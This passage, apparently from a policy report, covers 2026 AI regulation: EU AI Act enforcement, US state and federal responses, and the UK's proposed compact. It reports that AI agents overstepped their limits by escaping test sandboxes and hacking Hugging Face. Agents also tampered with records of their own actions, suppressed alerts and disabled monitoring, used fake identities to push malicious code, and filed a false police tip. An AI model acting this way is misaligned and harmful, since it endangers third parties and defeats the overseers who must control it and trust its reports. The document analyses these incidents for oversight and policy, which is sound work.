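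The Commission also offered signatories leniency in the first year. If a company did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply. This made signing easier, which may explain why so many large developers accepted a text that some of them had criticised. It also makes the number of signatures in August 2025 a poor measure of how many companies were already doing what the Code required.

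### The year without enforcement

The Commission had planned to partly make up for its missing powers by relying on a panel of independent scientists to alert it to dangerous models, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. Under the Act, such an alert can lead the Commission to request information, evaluate a model or classify it as posing systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). During the first year, though, the AI Office would have had few formal tools for following up on an alert.

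The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel was intended to cover the twelve-month gap, but it was not in place for the first ten months.

Supervision in that year depended on informal contact. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler described the approach as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in dealings with the EU, so the account is first-hand but gives only the providers' side.

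The best evidence on compliance concerns the training-data summaries, because the Act requires companies to publish them and anyone can check. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some had also failed to answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright. The duty to publish summaries was already binding, and the Commission had supplied a template, but it could not yet penalise the companies that ignored this duty.

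However, a missing summary is not always a breach, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. For those models, the interim period since ChatGPT's release will last 4.7 years rather than 3.7. As companies release new models, this exception covers fewer of the models people use, so it is a poor excuse for a company that launched new models during the year.

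There is much less evidence on safety. Signatories send their model reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only in some circumstances, so outsiders cannot easily check the reports. The independent reviews of companies' safety frameworks and disclosures from this period have mixed findings, and none was designed to test compliance with the Act.

Some companies did more as the deadline approached. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such an account is useful to a regulator, but it is the company's own description of its work.

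### The powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents and information from providers. If these are not enough, or if it suspects systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

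In the grace year before enforcement began, the AI Office could use only persuasion, the bottom level of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. It can now also use the sanctions at the higher levels.

Of the Commission's powers, the power to evaluate models goes furthest beyond what companies had promised voluntarily. Under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. It can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which should make it harder for the provider to learn what they are testing for.

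Using these powers requires people with scarce skills. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute.

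The Code provides for outside evaluators, who could add capacity. But evaluators may lack independence if the developer chooses and pays them, and the European Commission had to consult experts on how independent and qualified evaluators should be required to be.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. They were "simple" requests, the mildest formal step, but companies still had to reply. Euractiv explained that if a company did not, the Commission could send another request and then fine it for failing to answer.

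More than 30 companies had to answer questions about how they complied with the copyright rules, including developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the AI Office wanted to know how these developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. The office also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

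Virkkunen said that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This fits the idea of responsive regulation, but the process is harder to judge from outside because she did not name the companies.

The AI Office later pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission said its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and how well people can monitor new models.

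According to a Commission spokesperson quoted in the press and summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and where in the EU they had effects. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, and whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. A voluntary report can leave out any of these points, but a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request risks a fine.

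On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

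Several organisations and members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to go further. In an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, they called for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves. For example, a developer reports how much computing power it used, and that figure determines whether the Act presumes that its model poses systemic risk. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

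Four months into enforcement, the AI Office has sent companies requests for information, opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies can yet tell whether the replies were good or whether the requests led to safer practices.

The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure of the rules' effect, because a duty to report will increase reports even if fewer incidents occur. Researchers could get a better measure by counting how many new models had adequate training-data summaries before and after the requests of 24 August. That would measure compliance with one duty, though not the safety of the models.

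### Whether the Act covers testing

The planned investigations raise a legal question because both companies' agents escaped during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reported that lawyers have argued this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

Legislators did not want a university or a start-up to have to meet the full requirements before trying out an idea. Rules that penalised every bad result could also discourage careful testing, because a company has to test for dangerous behaviour to find it.

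People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the opposite, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The text of the Act partly supports this view. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and they can learn this before release. Both provisions imply that the Act covers at least some of what a company does before release.

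The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase normally refers to planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic had intended to keep their tests contained, so it is unclear whether an accidental escape would count as real-world testing.

Whether the exclusion applies may depend on which models the companies were testing. It would be hard to apply to a model already on sale in the EU, and easiest to apply to one the company never released. If the companies' lawyers are right about unreleased models, the interim period for testing them did not end in August 2026. Developers would then face binding EU rules on model risks only once they release a model, although an agent can attack another organisation before then.

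### A postponement and a new ban

In 2026 the EU used a single amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, to postpone one set of AI rules and add another. The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. They also cover remote biometric identification, including live facial recognition where EU countries let police use it under exceptions to the AI Act's general ban.

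| Rule | Original date | Date under the Omnibus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Ban on "nudification" tools | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that sells recruitment software has to show that its data, documentation and human oversight are good enough, and the standards are supposed to explain what "good enough" means. Preparations do appear to have been late. According to Uuk, the Commission was still asking for comments in November 2026 on a template with which some users of high-risk systems must assess the systems' effects on people's rights. Without the postponement,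 the duty to carry out these assessments would have applied since August.

Critics saw the delay as a concession to industry, which had lobbied for it. Both accounts can be true. Company experts do much of the work on technical standards, so tying the law's start to the standards would give industry some influence over when the law begins. The Commission first proposed such a link, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. Legislators made those dates fixed instead, so further delays to the standards will not postpone the duties unless the EU amends the law again.

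The nudification ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as the Act's ninth prohibited practice. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children and spread them on X. The ban began to apply about eleven months later. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but sexual images are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

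The EU could act much faster on these images than on high-risk systems partly because the victims were identifiable and the harm was easy to understand. A biased recruitment system, by contrast, may reject people who never learn that software was involved. Legislators could also state the ban in a sentence or two, and companies needed no new standards to understand it. Few companies were willing to defend nudification tools in public, whereas high-risk duties require thousands of organisations to set up procedures, and many of them had an interest in delay. This fits Parson's finding that governments control a new technology more easily when its harms are familiar.

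Timing also helped. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, two months before the scandal, so legislators could add a ban to a bill already under negotiation. They also wanted to pass the bill before August 2026, when the first high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. They had already agreed on the principle behind the ban, because a 2024 directive requires every EU country to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. The ban extended that principle to the companies whose tools make the images.

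The ban followed the scandal quickly, but DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, had gone on sale in June 2019. Measured from that date, the interim period for nudification tools lasted almost seven and a half years, about twice as long as the one for general-purpose models.

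## Incidents with frontier models and who could act on them

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, acted against outside organisations in at least three episodes. The agents' operators were testing the models or using them internally, and had not asked for any of these actions. California's law on frontier models had been in force for six months, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The incidents were an early test of whether the new laws gave the authorities more information or control than they had before.

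### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some agents left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 July.

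Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had said anything publicly. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

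Accounts differ on whether OpenAI noticed the problem on its own. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered unusual activity before it and Hugging Face were in contact, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's August technical report describes earlier signs. Agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in early July. The dispute matters for any reporting law because a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

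### METR's investigation

OpenAI brought in METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 joined the attack.

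METR concluded from the investigation that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both publicly described the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including the dates it covered. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's internal inquiry, its plans to prevent a repeat, or a later attack in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

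METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had influenced some of its judgements during drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. It did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Still, OpenAI cooperated beyond its original plan of a single two-day visit, inviting the team back twice and supplying more data after METR pointed out gaps.

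The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

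### The state attorneys general

State officials first used their general powers over business conduct. In early August, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A preservation demand produces no information by itself, but it makes deleting records riskier for a company. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

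According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported in its account of the filing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. California had used its legal power to get a fuller count, but it still lacked most of the details when it sued.

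California is relying on two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisance. Under the first, the state argues that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. Since a company's voluntary assurances can be used against it in this way, other developers have a reason to test more carefully or make vaguer promises.

The penalties are hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court might also count misleading statements as a separate violation for each customer who received them, which would make the total much larger. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change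 its practices. An order to change practices would probably matter more than the fine, because it could set binding conditions for future testing.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The company said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

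Criminal law is a poor fit for this intrusion. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, is aimed at people who gain access intentionally, and OpenAI had not told its agents to break into another company's servers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the act.

### An incident at the UK's testing body

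The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. According to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the institute ran two cybersecurity challenges 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

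In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Agents also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The maintainer refused, and the AI Security Institute knows of no resulting harm. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and disclosed it publicly by 5 August.

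The institute was responsible for running the test and was also the main investigator. It called the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A public body may find it easier to disclose such an incident than a company that could lose customers, but the institute still chose to disclose it promptly.

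More evidence followed in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, described replays of the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were being tested, so the improvement may not fully carry over to real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

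The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the results do not measure the risk from the version customers use. They are useful because two organisations with different interests voluntarily examined the same behaviour. The institute needs developers' permission to access their models, and no British statute required Anthropic to assess the incident.

### The false police tip

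On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage to any investigation. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). At least ten weeks passed between the tip and Anthropic's public report.

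The delay is more worrying than the harm, because when the victim cannot identify the source, discovery depends on the operator's own monitoring. Hugging Face has a security team that could recognise an attack, but a police officer reading a plausible message has no easy way to tell that it came from an AI agent under test. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so laws limited to the most powerful models may not cover similar incidents.

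### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report, or for breaching their framework, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

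All the developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
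3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold. The first three categories clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the fourth applied is less clear. METR found that agents had tried to tamper with records of their own actions, which resembles an attempt to deceive the developer. It is debatable whether OpenAI's evaluation, which was designed to measure hacking, counts as one designed to elicit deception. Even if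 it does not, the state would still have to find that the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk for the fourth category to apply.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and California cites this disclosure in its lawsuit. The fourth category could matter more here, because the incident may have happened outside an evaluation. Nobody outside the state and the company can easily check whether OpenAI reported it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

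A duty to report the Hugging Face attack would have added little to what the public learned about it. OpenAI disclosed the attack within 15 days anyway, and the state's form requires only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The duty would have been more valuable for the dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. It would not have sped up the discovery of the false police tip, because the 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident.

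New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came too late for all these cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's law, but some differences remain:

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
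|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and comply with it | Large developers must publish one and comply with it |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Oversight | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

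MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text also dropped a requirement for third-party audits and lowered the proposed fines. But the new office can write further rules, so New York could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for its legislature. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

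OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, five weeks after the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed the law. OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or it may rather have a defined duty that also binds its competitors than face open-ended public nuisance lawsuits. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished. He had written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

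*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. That is a sensible answer to the problem Collingridge described, but the law's high reporting threshold undermines that purpose by excluding near misses that legislators could learn from before someone dies. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

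### Early access and export controls

Meanwhile, the federal government had created its own interim arrangement for the release of new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

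Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The government says companies take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. President Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

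Lawfare's argument about incentives is persuasive. A developer does not need a formal permit, but it has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market. That gives it good reason to agree to a request. The harshest sanction in this enforcement pyramid came from a law written to control exports, not to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

An ordinary licensing law would usually specify what a developer must prove, how long officials may take and how the developer can appeal. Companies and the public know much less about the federal framework. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It is reasonable to keep some test results secret because they could help an attacker, but secrecy about the framework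 makes it hard to tell whether officials treat developers consistently, or whether withdrawing the two models made anyone safer.

Export controls were nevertheless the fastest legal tool used on frontier models in 2026. They took products off the market in the same month that the government announced its framework, while California's lawsuit had produced no order by early December. The main argument for flexible powers is that they let a government act before it has worked out detailed rules.

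Early access would have done little to prevent the July incidents, because they happened during testing and internal use. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, and a developer may run a model internally for months before the government's 30 days begin. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both the Hugging Face attack and the British test, even though its release had already gone through the federal arrangement.

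### The FTC inquiry and the Manchester Compact

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

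The FTC's existing power over unfair or deceptive practices lets it compel companies to answer questions, and it can examine several developers at once. Like California's deception claim, this power may be harder to use against a company that made no promises about a risk than against one that made ambitious promises and fell short. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any findings. The European Commission has also demanded answers from both companies under the AI Act.

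On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026).

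Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement between governments could reduce the fear that strict rules in one country will help competitors elsewhere. But it could also become a reason for delay, even though British ministers could start requiring incident reports at home while they negotiate. The compact has no agreed text yet, so it is too early to tell whether it would require countries to act if a company failed to report.

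### What disclosure and legal power supplied

The three incidents differed more in how people discovered them than in how much harm they did.

| | Hugging Face attack | UK institute's test | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | From 11 July | 25–28 July | July |
| Known harm | Access to five customer datasets | None found | A false tip, marked as spam |
| First public disclosure | Hugging Face, after 5 days | The institute, within 11 days | Anthropic, after at least 10 weeks |
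| Main investigators | OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, then state attorneys general | The institute and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who could compel answers | State attorneys general, the FTC and perhaps the European Commission | The FTC and perhaps the European Commission, from the developers only | The FTC and perhaps the European Commission |

The European Commission's position is uncertain because the AI Act excludes some testing before a model's release.

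Nearly all the technical understanding of these incidents came from voluntary disclosure. METR published its findings less than seven weeks after the attack, long before any court could have obtained similar evidence, and its investigators had skills that few attorneys general have on staff. The British institute's replay of its own test was similarly informative. Neither study would have been possible if the operators had kept the incidents secret.

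Officials used their legal powers to get information that the companies had chosen not to publish, most importantly OpenAI's larger count of loss-of-control incidents. Those powers also made records harder to destroy and let officials challenge incomplete answers. But the attorneys general and the FTC acted after the incidents, and none of them is known to have stopped an agent or changed a test before harm occurred. Hugging Face stopped the July attack with its own defences.

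Some important information is still missing. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent a repeat, and no outside body has published a full account of the more than 80 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters when its report and METR's appeared. An evaluator with METR's expertise and a legal right to documents would fill much of this gap. It could choose its own scope, and the developer could still ask it to withhold details that would help attackers.

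### Incidents that nobody disclosed

Published reports cannot be used to estimate how often frontier models cause such incidents. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED, which noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers may have had failures they did not disclose. If every major lab has identified the same problem, as OpenAI's spokesperson said, the public record is missing cases. California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal people's data, but no law in force there requires AI developers to tell the public when their agents carry out a hack.

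The missing cases also distort comparisons between companies. A developer that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, and will attract more subpoenas. The FTC is now investigating both companies that disclosed incidents. Investigators need to question them, but if only the candid companies face consequences, others will learn to disclose less. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage.

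OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents is also hard to interpret, because the number of tests is unknown and the company may have defined a loss of control differently from its competitors. The British institute, which did publish its number of runs, found that agents took unauthorised action in ten of 122, or about 8%. That rate applies only to two unusually risky challenges with safeguards switched off.
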